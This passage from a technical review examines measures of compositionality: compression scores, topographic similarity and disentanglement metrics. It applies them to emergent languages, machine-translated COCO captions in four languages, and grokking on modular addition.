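| Images, one target | 1,124 | 1.76 | 1.01 | 2.99 | 1.64 | 0.04 |
| Images, set of targets | 396 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.43 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Images, shared concept | 351 | 1.89 | 1.43 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 0.17 |

A holistic language, with one unanalysable word for each whole meaning, should have large meanings and low topographic similarity. The paper reports no obvious correlation between meaning size and topographic similarity, and warns that the sample is too small for firm conclusions. The five rows give a Spearman correlation of 0.7, although the prediction implies a negative one. Unrelated scores would give a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, nearly a quarter of the time. The paper suggests that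 single symbols may carry partial meanings and need to be combined to express even one attribute value.

Topographic similarity has a correlation of −0.8 with polysemy but only −0.1 with synonymy. Description length would also penalise unresolved polysemy more than synonymy, but these correlations mostly reflect the difference between the two types of game.

The size of the dictionary is a more direct clue to description length. The game with four attributes has 16 attribute values and 256 possible objects, so a positional code would need 16 entries and an arbitrary code would need 256. The algorithm found 223. Many of these may be rare or spurious, because the algorithm continues until it runs out of forms or meanings. Still, the language looks more compositional when judged by its average of 1.37 attribute values per meaning than when judged by its 223 dictionary entries.

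### Grammars for messages alone

Van der Wal and colleagues come closest to measuring description length in emergent languages, but they describe only the messages. Their agents played a game with images of coloured shapes, using messages of up to 3, 5 or 10 symbols and vocabularies of 6, 13 or 27. A parser grouped the symbols of each distinct message into a tree, and a second program labelled the groups. It merged labels to reduce the sum of two lengths:

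- **Grammar description length** is the number of bits needed to state the grammar.
- **Data description length** is the negative log-likelihood of the messages under that grammar.

Elmoznino and colleagues write K(p_w) for the length of a language's description and K(W|p_w) for the length of the sentences written in it. Both are separate from K(f) and K(Z|W,f). The positional code and the random codebook for 49 meanings use the same 49 messages, so any grammar would give them the same two lengths. Their semantics differ in length, at 25 bits for the positional code and 209 bits for the random codebook.

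Messages of up to three or five symbols showed no more structure than random ones. The table gives the published results for messages of up to ten symbols with a vocabulary of 27, obtained with the parser the researchers found more suitable. The shuffled language keeps the symbols of each message but randomises their order, and the structured language comes from a simple hand-written grammar.

| Language | Grammar description length | Data description length per message |
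|---|---|---|
| Emergent | 140,000 | 34.5 |
| Shuffled | 1,400,000 | 22.3 |
| Random | 2,200,000 | 18.9 |
| Structured | 980 | 23.8 |

The emergent languages have much shorter grammars than the random language but need more bits per message. Van der Wal and colleagues explain that the random language's grammar memorised its messages and couldn't parse any message outside the set used to build it. The emergent languages' grammars parsed 96% of new messages from the same language and only about 1% of random sequences.

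The data description lengths seem to be about 1.44 times too high, perhaps because they were converted from natural logarithms to bits twice. Picking one of 8,986 memorised messages takes 13.1 bits, and multiplying this by 1.44 gives the 18.9 in the table. The error doesn't affect comparisons of data description lengths between languages, but it does affect the sum of the two lengths.

With that correction, and if the grammar lengths are in bits, the emergent languages take about 40 bits per message in total. Writing the ten symbols separately takes about 44 bits, since the agents used only about 21 of the 27 symbols, so the grammar saves roughly 10%. The random language takes about 258 bits per message in total, although writing its symbols separately would also take only 44. The large gap in grammar length between emergent and random languages is mostly due to how badly the method describes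 random messages.

The grammars contained almost no word classes (groups of symbols that can replace one another), but they did contain recurring groups of neighbouring symbols. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that the symbols are more like letters than words. If so, posdis and bosdis would often be measuring fragments of words in these languages too.

An older method measures the description length of the mapping itself. According to *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, Brighton (2003) induced morphemes from simulated languages by searching for a short finite-state transducer, a simple machine that converts between sequences. The transducer links forms to meanings, so its length is much closer to K(f) than a grammar's is. But the method assumes a strict correspondence between form and meaning, which languages developed by neural networks don't appear to have.

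## Image captions in four natural languages

Elmoznino and colleagues also compared their compression score with topographic similarity on photograph captions in French, Spanish, German and Japanese. The two scores differ most for Japanese, which has the highest compression score by a small margin but the lowest topographic similarity.

### The caption experiment

The data were 414,010 English captions from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of labelled photographs. Elmoznino and colleagues chose captions because they expected common words and simple structures. A model with 3.3 billion parameters translated each caption into the four languages, and a multilingual sentence-embedding model with 278 million parameters turned each translation into a vector. Such models give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, so the vectors served as the meanings, Z, and the translations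 as the sentences, W^L. The researchers left English out because the embedding model was probably trained on far more English than any other language.

To estimate K(Z|W^L), they trained a network to predict each vector from its caption and added up the prequential code length, using three random seeds. The four languages had nearly equal compression scores. Topographic similarity was near zero for most of them and about −0.2 for Japanese.

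Four languages are too few to show much about whether two scores rank languages alike. If the rankings were unrelated, the language with the highest compression score would have the lowest topographic similarity a quarter of the time.

The paper says the researchers kept one caption per image, but this can't be right, because the subsets listed in TensorFlow's *coco_captions* add up to only 123,287 images. *MSCOCO 2014 Captions Dataset* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2024) reports 82,783 training images with five captions each, or 413,915 captions. The experiment therefore probably used nearly all the training captions, about five per photograph. When a learner reaches a new caption, it has often already seen another description of the same scene, which may make the new caption's vector easier to predict. This should affect all four languages about equally.

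### What the compression score leaves out

Elmoznino and colleagues didn't measure the numerator, K(Z). They assumed that it was about the same for every language, because linguists commonly take languages to be equally able to express ideas. Only relative scores are then available. For two languages A and B,

$$\frac{C^A(Z)}{C^B(Z)} = \frac{K(Z^B\mid W^B)}{K(Z^A\mid W^A)}$$

A language whose vectors take 10% fewer bits to describe, given the captions, has a score about 11% higher. But the experiment can't show whether any of the scores is above 1, the value for an arbitrary mapping.

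The assumption matters because each language has its own set of vectors. If the embedding model gave every Japanese caption the same vector, those vectors would take almost no bits to describe, and assuming K(Z) is equal across languages would give Japanese an enormous score. Its true score would be about 1, because the captions would barely shorten an already tiny description. A milder version could occur in practice. Japanese nouns usually don't mark number, so a translation may not show whether there is one dog or several. If the Japanese vectors contain less information for reasons like this, Japanese would score slightly higher without being any more compositional.

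The assumption has a reasonable defence. The model's developers trained it to give a translation nearly the same vector as the original sentence, so the four sets of vectors should be similar. However, this training also makes equal scores less informative. One network computed all the vectors, so a program that contains this network can reproduce them from the captions with almost no corrections. At 32 bits per parameter, that program is about 8.9 billion bits long, whichever language it reads. The ideal K(Z|W^L) therefore has the same upper limit for all four languages. The values can differ below that limit, since a program for one language can leave out anything that only the others need. But we'd expect a network trained to give translations similar vectors to produce similar scores even if the languages themselves differ.

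The prequential learner also started with the embedding model's pretrained word embeddings, the vectors that represent words or pieces of words. It had the same architecture as that model, and Elmoznino and colleagues reset only the later layers because about 400,000 captions seemed too few to learn so many word embeddings from scratch. They acknowledge that the result is strictly an estimate of K(Z|embeddings(W^L)).

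In effect, the receiver is given a dictionary and only has to learn how words combine. For the positional code with 49 meanings, the dictionary accounts for all 24.6 bits of the semantics, so a receiver that already had it would need almost no further information. In the caption experiment, a language with many irregular word forms would avoid many of the bits needed to learn them. The dictionary may also be better for some languages than for others, depending on how much text in each language the embedding model was trained on.

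Chunk size is less of a problem here than in the object reference game. The chunk boundaries were spaced logarithmically from 1,000 captions to the full data set, each about 1.5 times the last. The untrained network predicted only the first 1,000 captions, or 0.24% of the total. The final chunk contained about a third of the captions, which the network predicted after training on the other two thirds.

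Whether the languages' scores are "nearly equal" also depends on how finely the vectors are rounded. Suppose the prediction errors take 5 bits per number in one language and 6 in another, and these bits make up nearly all of the code length. The second language then scores 17% lower. Rounding 100 times more finely adds 6.64 bits per number to both, which shrinks the gap to 8%. The appendix on the caption experiment doesn't state the rounding step, so we can't interpret the size of the small differences between languages.

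One control would be to replace every tenth French caption with an arbitrary string. This would show how far the score falls when a known fraction of the language stops being compositional. If the score barely moved, near-equal scores among real languages would be weak evidence that they are equally compositional.

### Could script or sentence length make topographic similarity negative?

As with the synthetic data, Elmoznino and colleagues don't say which sentence distance they used. They also don't say how they split captions into symbols. Their released code should settle both points, but until someone checks it, we can only ask which choices could produce a value of −0.2. The calculations below are not published results.

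The number of symbols alone can't explain a difference in topographic similarity. If Japanese needed twice as many symbols for every caption, all its sentence distances would roughly double, and multiplying one list of distances by a constant doesn't change its correlation with another.

A language's writing system can eliminate the correlation but doesn't easily make it negative. Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces would treat most captions as a single long word. Any two different captions would then be at distance 1, and identical captions at distance 0. Identical captions also have identical vectors, which makes the correlation slightly positive. If some captions contained one space, pairs that included such a caption would be at distance 2. For the correlation to be −0.2, the vectors in those pairs would have to be at least 0.4 standard deviations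 closer together than the vectors in other pairs. A stray space seems unlikely to have such a large effect.

Sentence length is a better candidate explanation. Two unrelated captions share few words, so their edit distance is close to the number of words in the longer one. Hamming distance gives nearly the same result if the program pads short captions with blanks. For most pairs, then, the distance between sentences mainly measures length. If longer captions tend to have vectors closer to the mean vector, the correlation will be negative. This could happen if the embedding model averages over the words of a caption, because averages of many words vary less.

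Even a weak effect would be enough to bring topographic similarity down to −0.2. If caption lengths follow a normal distribution, the length of the longer caption in a pair has a correlation of 0.86 with the combined length of both. Combined length would therefore need a correlation of only −0.23 with vector distance, which would account for about 5% of the variance in vector distances.

Word order might explain why Japanese differs from the other languages. Length doesn't, since all four translations of a long English caption are likely to be long. In French, a caption of a cat sitting on a table begins with "un chat", while the usual Japanese order is roughly "table-on sitting cat". If the program used Hamming distance, which compares captions position by position, two French captions about cats would often match at the start. Two Japanese ones would share their last word, which would line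 up only if the captions had the same length. Matching words raise the correlation, so French might have enough matches to offset the effect of length when Japanese does not. This explanation doesn't work for edit distance, which can line up words in different positions.

The usual way to find the zero point of topographic similarity is to shuffle the vectors among all the captions. This wouldn't detect a length effect, because it also breaks the link between caption length and vectors. A better test would shuffle the vectors only among captions of the same length. If the average topographic similarity over these shuffles was still about −0.2, length would explain the result.

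### Why the other values are near zero

Even without a length effect, topographic similarity would probably be low, because Pearson's correlation gives every pair of captions equal weight and nearly all pairs compare unrelated scenes, such as a pizza and a snowboarder. The 414,010 captions form about 86 billion pairs. If each of the 82,783 photographs has five captions, about 828,000 of those pairs, or roughly one in 100,000, describe the same photograph.

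If one pair in 1,000 is three standard deviations closer than usual in both wording and meaning, and the two distances are unrelated in all other pairs, the overall correlation is only 0.009. With one close pair in 100, it is still 0.08. In the code for 49 meanings, by contrast, a quarter of all pairs differed in just one attribute.

Among related captions, similar wording is also a poor indicator of similar meaning. "Two people eat pizza" and "A couple is having pizza" mean nearly the same thing, but changing the first into the second takes four word edits. Changing the first into "Two people eat outside" takes only one, even though the meaning changes more.

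### Are the four languages equally compositional?

The caption experiment is fairly good evidence that this form of topographic similarity doesn't work on free text. A score near zero would normally suggest an arbitrary code, but French readers can understand French captions they have never seen, so these captions aren't arbitrary. The reasons for the low score also apply to other large collections of varied sentences. The experiment is weaker evidence against topographic similarity in general, because a sentence distance that treats "couple" and "two people" as similar might give a much higher correlation, although it would build some of the semantics into the score.

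The experiment provides much less support for the claim that the languages are equally compositional. All four sets of sentences are machine translations of the same English captions and may keep some English phrasing. Elmoznino and colleagues inspected some of the French, German and Japanese translations and found them to be good, but none of them spoke Spanish. They also warn that both models may have been trained on unequal amounts of text in each language, and that sentence embeddings probably don't capture everything people understand from a sentence. Three of the four languages are European. Repeating the training with three seeds measures variation between runs, not between languages.

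A fairer comparison would use captions written by native speakers and the same vectors for every language, such as vectors computed from the photographs, so that K(Z) would be equal across languages. The description of the vectors given the captions would still have to include any visual details the captions left out, which might create a new problem if speakers of different languages mention different details.

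Linguists have long debated a related claim, that all languages are equally complex overall because a language that is more complicated in one respect is simpler in another. Elmoznino and colleagues cite Joseph and Newmeyer's (2012) history of the idea, subtitled "The rise and fall of a consensus". Such trade-offs don't always appear. *Syllable Complexity and Morphological Synthesis* (Easterday, Stave and colleagues, 2021) reports a positive correlation between syllable complexity and the tendency to build words from many morphemes. Simplicity elsewhere could still make languages equally complex overall, but this has to be demonstrated.

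The equal values of K(Z) also assume equal expressive power, which is different from equal complexity. Two languages can express the same ideas even if one needs far more rules to do so. With K(Z) equal, the relative compression scores depend only on the length of the semantics and the corrections, so a complicated sound system or a large set of arbitrary spelling rules would hardly affect them. Even a perfect estimate of C^L(Z) for every language would therefore address only part of the dispute.

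### Posdis and bosdis on captions

Captions lack the labelled attributes that the disentanglement scores of Chaabouni and colleagues require. Some attributes would often have no value, such as the colour of the bus in a photograph without a bus. Posdis also needs each position to have a stable role, but "dog" moves from the second position in "A dog sleeps" to the fourth in "A small brown dog sleeps" without changing its meaning.

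COCO labels many of the objects in its photographs, so researchers could calculate bosdis using the presence of each type of object as an attribute, but the score would be hard to interpret. Suppose that the captions contain 10,000 different words, that 80 of them each appear exactly when a different type of labelled object is present, and that the objects occur independently. If the other words carry no information about the labels, bosdis is 0.008, because the formula gives "on" and "quickly" the same weight as "dog". The score would mostly reflect how little of the vocabulary the labels cover. Calculating bosdis for only the 80 object names would give a score of 1, but only because someone had chosen words that match the labels.

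One could also compute the mutual information gap from the same object labels and the embedding vectors. It would then measure whether individual dimensions of the embedding model correspond to individual types of object, which is a property of the model more than of French or Japanese.

### Geometry and compression in other studies of language

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, use a different geometric measure, intrinsic dimension. This is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point within a cloud of vectors, which may be far fewer than the number of entries in each vector. They found that the intrinsic dimension of a language model's representations of a data set reflects how compositional the data set is, and that this relationship arises from linguistic features the model learns during training.

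Linear and non-linear measures of dimension gave very different results. The points (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t) illustrate how the two can differ. They lie on a closed curve, and the non-linear dimension is 1 because t alone specifies each point. The linear dimension is 4 because no flat subspace with fewer than four dimensions contains the whole curve. Lee and colleagues conclude that non-linear dimension encodes the semantic aspects of how language is composed, while linear dimension encodes the superficial ones.

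Intrinsic dimension is closely related to description length. If the vectors lie on a smooth surface of dimension d, halving the rounding step adds about d bits to the description of each one. Intrinsic dimension is therefore a guide to K(Z), which Elmoznino and colleagues assumed to be equal across languages. Measuring it for the four sets of caption vectors would be an easy way to check that assumption. If the Japanese vectors had a lower dimension than the French ones, both the assumption and the slightly higher score for Japanese would be in doubt.

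Common estimators of intrinsic dimension also use distances between vectors, but mainly distances to nearest neighbours. Billions of comparisons between unrelated sentences therefore don't dominate the result, as they do in topographic similarity. This suggests that a distance-based measure can be informative about free text if it focuses on close pairs. But intrinsic dimension depends only on the vectors Z, so it can't show whether a particular language maps onto them simply.

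In *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, Futrell and Hahn start from the sentences instead and measure complexity as predictive information, the mutual information between the earlier and later parts of a sequence. In simulations, codes that minimised predictive information broke messages into parts in a way that resembles natural language.

A measure of the sentences alone can't distinguish the positional code for 49 meanings from the random codebook, but such a measure can distinguish some codes when certain meanings are more common than others, as in real language. For example, if two independent yes-or-no attributes are each "yes" 10% of the time and each symbol encodes one attribute, the mutual information between the symbols is 0. If the first symbol encodes whether the attributes differ and the second encodes one of them, the mutual information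 is 0.21 bits. If each attribute were "yes" half the time, it would be 0 for both codes, and the measure couldn't distinguish them.

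## How compression scores depend on the learner and the description language

When a compression score disagrees with topographic similarity or posdis, the cause may be the definition of compression or the estimate of it. The definition doesn't fix a programming language, and practical estimates replace the shortest program with whatever a particular network manages to learn. Either choice can change how codes rank. (The calculations for specific codes below follow from the definitions and are not published results.)

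### The invariance theorem

Any general-purpose programming language can run programs written in another one if it first reads an interpreter. The shortest program for x in language U is therefore no longer than the shortest one in language V plus an interpreter for V. The same holds in the other direction, so there is a constant c such that, for every x,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \leq c$$

The difference between the complexities of two objects can then shift by up to 2c.

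Elmoznino and colleagues think people often exaggerate this problem, because the constant should be fairly small for any reasonable language without built-in commands for specific objects. This is a good argument for K(Z), which grows with the data, but a weaker one for the semantics, which stay the same size. In the example of 1,000 draws from 49 meanings, using a language that needed 100 more bits to describe the positional code's semantics would lower the code's score from 228 to 45. More draws would raise both scores, but the lower one would remain about a fifth of the higher one.

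The choice among reasonable languages can also change the ranking of the modular code, whose short description assumed that modular arithmetic was built in. In Python, the decoder is the 19-character expression `4*(s+t)%7,4*(s-t)%7`, which takes 152 bits at 8 bits per character. Numbering the symbols and attribute values brings the total to 189 bits, just under the 209 bits of a random codebook. If Python wrote the remainder operator as " mod " instead of "%", the total would be 253 bits and the random codebook would rank first. Counting the program that reads the codebook could reverse the order again.

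With 31 values per attribute, the choice of description language hardly matters. The expression grows to 23 characters, which take 184 bits, and the numbering takes 338 bits, for a total of 522 bits, while a random codebook takes 8,142 bits.

*Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* leaves out such constants and assumes that the differences of interest are large enough for the constants not to matter. This assumption is safe for 961 meanings but not for 49.

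### How much data networks need for modular addition

When a neural network is used to estimate the compression score, its inductive biases replace the programming language. Modular addition is a popular test case because networks often memorise the training examples first and generalise much later, a delay called grokking. Decoding the modular code takes one modular addition and one subtraction, so grokking experiments are a reasonable guide to its prequential code length.

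*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 pairs of inputs. Networks trained on at least 60% of the pairs generalised immediately. Those trained on 30% to 50% generalised after a delay, and those trained on 10% or 20% hadn't generalised after 40,000 passes through the data. In another set of runs, however, networks trained on 20% generalised immediately, while those trained on 5% or 10% never did.

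Part of the networks' success may come from symmetry, since a + b equals b + a and one example therefore supplies the answer for the swapped pair. *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) removed the swapped pairs for modulus 53. Networks trained on half of the remaining pairs reached at most 85% accuracy, but those trained on 80% generalised. Subtraction, which the modular code also needs, lacks this symmetry.

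To see how such thresholds would affect a compression score, suppose a learner treats all unused meanings as equally likely until it has seen a certain share of the 12,769 meanings, then predicts the rest perfectly. Listing the meanings in arbitrary order takes 155,760 bits.

| Description of the modular code, 113 values per attribute | Bits | C^L(Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest known rule, including the numbering | 1,860 | 84 |
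| Learner that needs 20% of the meanings | 34,400 | 4.5 |
| Learner that needs 30% | 51,300 | 3.0 |
| Learner that needs 60% | 100,200 | 1.6 |

A positional code of the same size would score 127 with its two tables. The modular code's score is therefore fairly close to the positional code's under the rule, but near an arbitrary codebook's with these learners.

For some networks, larger codes wouldn't raise the score. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that networks in the kernel regime, where training barely changes their internal features, need a constant fraction of all pairs to learn modular addition. The proof concerns squared error, not accuracy. A learner that always needed 30% of the pairs would score about 3 regardless of the number of values, while the rule's score rises from about 4 with seven values to 84 with 113. Networks that leave the kernel regime can generalise from far less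 data, and the paper gives evidence that ordinary regularised training eventually finds such solutions.

### The learner as part of the description

Prequential code length also leaves out the learner. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives the full upper bound on the complexity of a data set as L_preq + K(T), where K(T) is the description length of the learner T. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) includes the architecture, starting weights, optimiser, hyperparameters and data augmentation in the equivalent term, and suggests the length of the source code, with its supporting libraries, as an upper bound on it.

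Even a 2,000-character training script takes 16,000 bits, nearly three times the 5,615 bits needed to list 1,000 draws from the 49 meanings. Adding the script's length to the denominator would push every code's score below 1. Leaving it out doesn't affect the order when the same learner is used for every language, because each language would need the same extra bits. But the scores then apply only to that learner. For example, writing the modular formula into the learner would reduce the modular code's description length to almost 0.

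The estimate of K(f) also depends on the learner. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, treated prequential coding as a way to encode both the model and the labels. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) objects that the bits encode only labels, not parameters. It then proves a version of this idea, in which the extra bits used during learning limit the description length of the trained parameters. That length is measured against the distribution of parameters that the training algorithm tends to produce, so semantics count as simple when the algorithm reaches them easily.

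Blier and Ollivier also measured how much the coding method matters. They encoded the labels of 60,000 handwritten digit images for a receiver who already had the images. Treating all ten digits as equally likely takes 199,000 bits. Their best variational code, which stores the network's weights as probability distributions, took 22,200 bits, and their best prequential code took 4,100. Relative to the 199,000 bits, these are compression ratios of 9 and 49 for the same data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the ratios were 1.9 and 3.7.

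The training procedure matters as well. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, compared four procedures:

- retraining from scratch after each chunk of data,
- continuing from the previous network after each chunk,
- updating the network continually while replaying old examples from memory, and
- doing the same with replayed examples read from disk.

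The experiments used 250 random hyperparameter settings per method on most data sets. The fourth procedure gave the shortest code lengths at nearly every computing budget, and the results improved greatly on previously published code lengths. The choice of optimiser seemed to matter less, since control runs with two other optimisers suggested that the results would carry over.

Architecture probably matters too, since learning speed correlated much less strongly with posdis for Chaabouni and colleagues' feed-forward receivers than for their recurrent ones.

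### Chunks and data order

Differences in code length often arise early in training, where coding the data in large chunks hides them. Bornschein and colleagues overlaid three handwritten digits in red, green and blue, and labelled each image with the red digit. Networks that saw all three colours eventually predicted almost as well as networks that saw only red, and accuracy on held-out images did not clearly favour either. Yet the code for red alone was about 430 bits shorter, and most of that difference arose in the first 2,000 of 100,000 examples.

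In the same way, a learner should need extra bits for a message with irrelevant symbols. But if an untrained network has to predict the first 1,000 items, as in the caption experiment, the score doesn't include all of those extra bits.

Data order also matters if the learner updates its probabilities only between chunks. A learner that makes exact updates after every item gets the same total in any order. In the positional code for 49 meanings, suppose an otherwise ideal learner retrains after every seven items. If the first seven meanings are (0, 0), (1, 1) and so on up to (6, 6), they reveal both tables. If the data instead go through all seven values of b for a = 0, then for a = 1 and so on, each chunk reveals only one new value of a.

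| Code | Retraining | Order | Bits | C^L(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | After every item | Any | 24.6 | 8.5 |
| Positional | After every seven | (0, 0) to (6, 6) first | 39 | 5.3 |
| Positional | After every seven | One value of a at a time | 106 | 2.0 |
| Random codebook | After every seven | Any | 224 | 0.93 |

These orders are extreme, and random ones would usually differ less. Bornschein and colleagues shuffled each data set once and kept that order, so their comparisons don't show how much the order matters. Averaging over several shuffles would be a simple precaution.

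### How a code with a short rule can score 1 or less

The modular code can score about 1 because the learner never finds the rule. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) reports a critical amount of data for modular addition, below which a network memorises its training examples but doesn't generalise. If the whole data set is smaller than this critical amount, each new item takes about as many bits to encode as it would with an arbitrary codebook.

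Early stopping can have the same effect even when there is enough data. In the same experiments, the network memorised all its training examples within 500 steps but needed about 3,500 to generalise at the critical size. If training ended when held-out loss stopped improving, it would probably end between those two points. Elmoznino and colleagues used early stopping for their emergent languages, which is sensible for most tasks but could end training before a network learns a rule that takes this long.

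An overconfident network can push the score well below 1. Suppose a network has memorised part of the modular code and gives 99% probability to one of the 49 meanings each time, but is right only as often as chance. Each new item then takes about 12 bits to encode, more than twice the 5.6 bits of a uniform guess, and C^L(Z) falls to about 0.36. To prevent this, Bornschein and colleagues adjusted each network's confidence using examples it had not yet trained on.

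An inefficient description of the network can also lower the compression score. Blier and Ollivier cite a digit classifier with 98.4% accuracy whose weights take more than 8.6 million bits to write out at 32 bits each. That description would give a compression ratio of at most 0.023, although the network had clearly learned how the images relate to their labels.

Capping the code length at K(Z) avoids scores below 1, but it also gives a score of 1 to a regular code whose rule the learner failed to learn. Trying several learners, including one that could represent the suspected rule, would help identify such codes.

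### Estimating C(Z) without given sentences

Elmoznino and colleagues proposed a discrete auto-encoder for estimating C(Z) but did not build it. The auto-encoder would have to find the sentences itself. Its encoder and decoder would train together with a learned prior that assigns each sentence a probability. The training loss would be K(W|p_w) + K(Z|W,f), the length of the sentences plus the length of the corrections.

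This loss leaves out K(p_w) and K(f), the complexities of the prior and the decoder. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest relying on neural networks' tendency to find simple solutions, or encouraging simplicity with weight penalties, dropout or periodic resets. Prequential coding would then estimate the two terms.

They expect stable training to be the main difficulty and discuss three approaches:

- **Vector-quantised auto-encoders** choose discrete symbols during training. That choice has no usable gradient, so they rely on approximations, and training is often unstable or collapses to degenerate solutions.
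- **Simplicial embeddings** start with weighted mixtures of words and gradually sharpen them into single words. They are easier to train, but can become numerically unstable as the mixtures sharpen, and it isn't obvious how to define a prior over mixtures.
- **Generative flow networks** learn to sample sentences in proportion to a reward. They avoid approximate gradients, but they have trouble exploring when few sentences earn much reward.

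Elmoznino and colleagues also warn that the result may be sensitive to architecture, hyperparameters and the amount of data. They concede that methods restricted to linear semantics might be more stable because they involve fewer choices.

A collapsed auto-encoder, which gives every vector the same sentence, would produce a misleading score. The sentences would take almost no bits to encode, and C(Z) would be about 1 whatever structure the vectors have.

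Even successful training might not determine the score. The loss is the sum of sentence bits and correction bits, but C(Z) depends on how the total is divided between them. Suppose two auto-encoders both describe Z in 100,000 bits. If one uses 20,000 bits for its sentences and language and the other uses 60,000, their scores are 1.25 and 2.5. Neither score is guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound on the true C(Z).

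### New structure in a whole

In *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, Elmoznino and four co-authors take a different approach, which doesn't require sentences or meanings. They describe an object x in two parts, a model that captures its regularities and the remaining details. The best model, m_x, gives the shortest total description, and the simplest model wins a tie. If x consists of two parts, a and b, the new structure in the whole is

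$$K(m_x \mid m_a, m_b)$$

This score is the number of bits needed to describe the best model of the whole, given the best models of the parts. Random detail belongs to the remainder rather than the models, so noise shouldn't affect this score the way it affects C(Z).

They compare the model to a program's library of reusable functions. If a block of code appears once in each half of a program, neither half needs a function for it, but the whole program is shorter with one, so joining the halves adds a function to the library. More uses of an existing function add nothing, and placing two unrelated libraries side by side adds almost nothing.

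The paper doesn't compare this measure with C(Z), but the examples below show how they differ. The first three rows use the default settings of the lookup-table experiment without noise, split into halves of 500 data points. The last row has four blocks of 1,000 random bits, two in each half, with one block common to both halves. All values are approximate.

| Data | New structure when the halves join | C(Z) |
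|---|---|---|
| One vector repeated 1,000 times | 0 | 1 |
| The same lookup table in both halves | 0 | 154 |
| A separate lookup table for each half | 0 | 77 |
| One random block shared by the halves | 1,000 bits | 1 |

The measures agree only on the repeated vector. C(Z) rises each time a lookup table is reused, so it doubles when the two halves share one table. The new measure counts only structure that appears when the halves are joined, so the shared table adds nothing, because the whole table can already be recovered from either half. The table does add new structure when the joined samples are so small that neither contains every word, so the paper records the score at every join in a tree of parts.

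The last row also depends on the kind of model. A library has to include the shared block in full, which takes 1,000 bits. A more flexible model could state only that two blocks match and leave their contents to the remainder. The total length would be about the same, so the tie-break would select this much simpler model, and the new structure would shrink to a few bits. C(Z) is ambiguous in a similar way, because a program could put the random bits in the sentences instead of the dictionary. The table assumes they go in the dictionary.

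To test the definition, Elmoznino and his co-authors used evolutionary search to generate strings and images with high scores. The strings had 128 symbols from an alphabet of eight, and the models were grammars. The high-scoring strings had fewer and shorter grammar rules but more levels of nesting than strings evolved only for high model complexity, K(m_x). The images had more unified motifs, although that experiment used only three random seeds.

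These scores also depend on the estimator. For the images, a pattern counts as structure only if a fitted network uses it to lower held-out loss by at least 2% and at least 0.02 bits per symbol. The paper leaves open how stable the scores are across compressors and optimisation procedures.

It doesn't test the new measure against topographic similarity or any disentanglement score. One way to apply the measure to a language would be to treat the messages as one part and the meanings as the other. With 1,000 draws from the 49 meanings and library-style models, the new structure would be the dictionary that links the two parts, which takes 25 bits for the positional code and 209 for the random codebook. The random codebook would therefore rank higher, whereas C^L(Z) and topographic similarity both rank the positional code higher.
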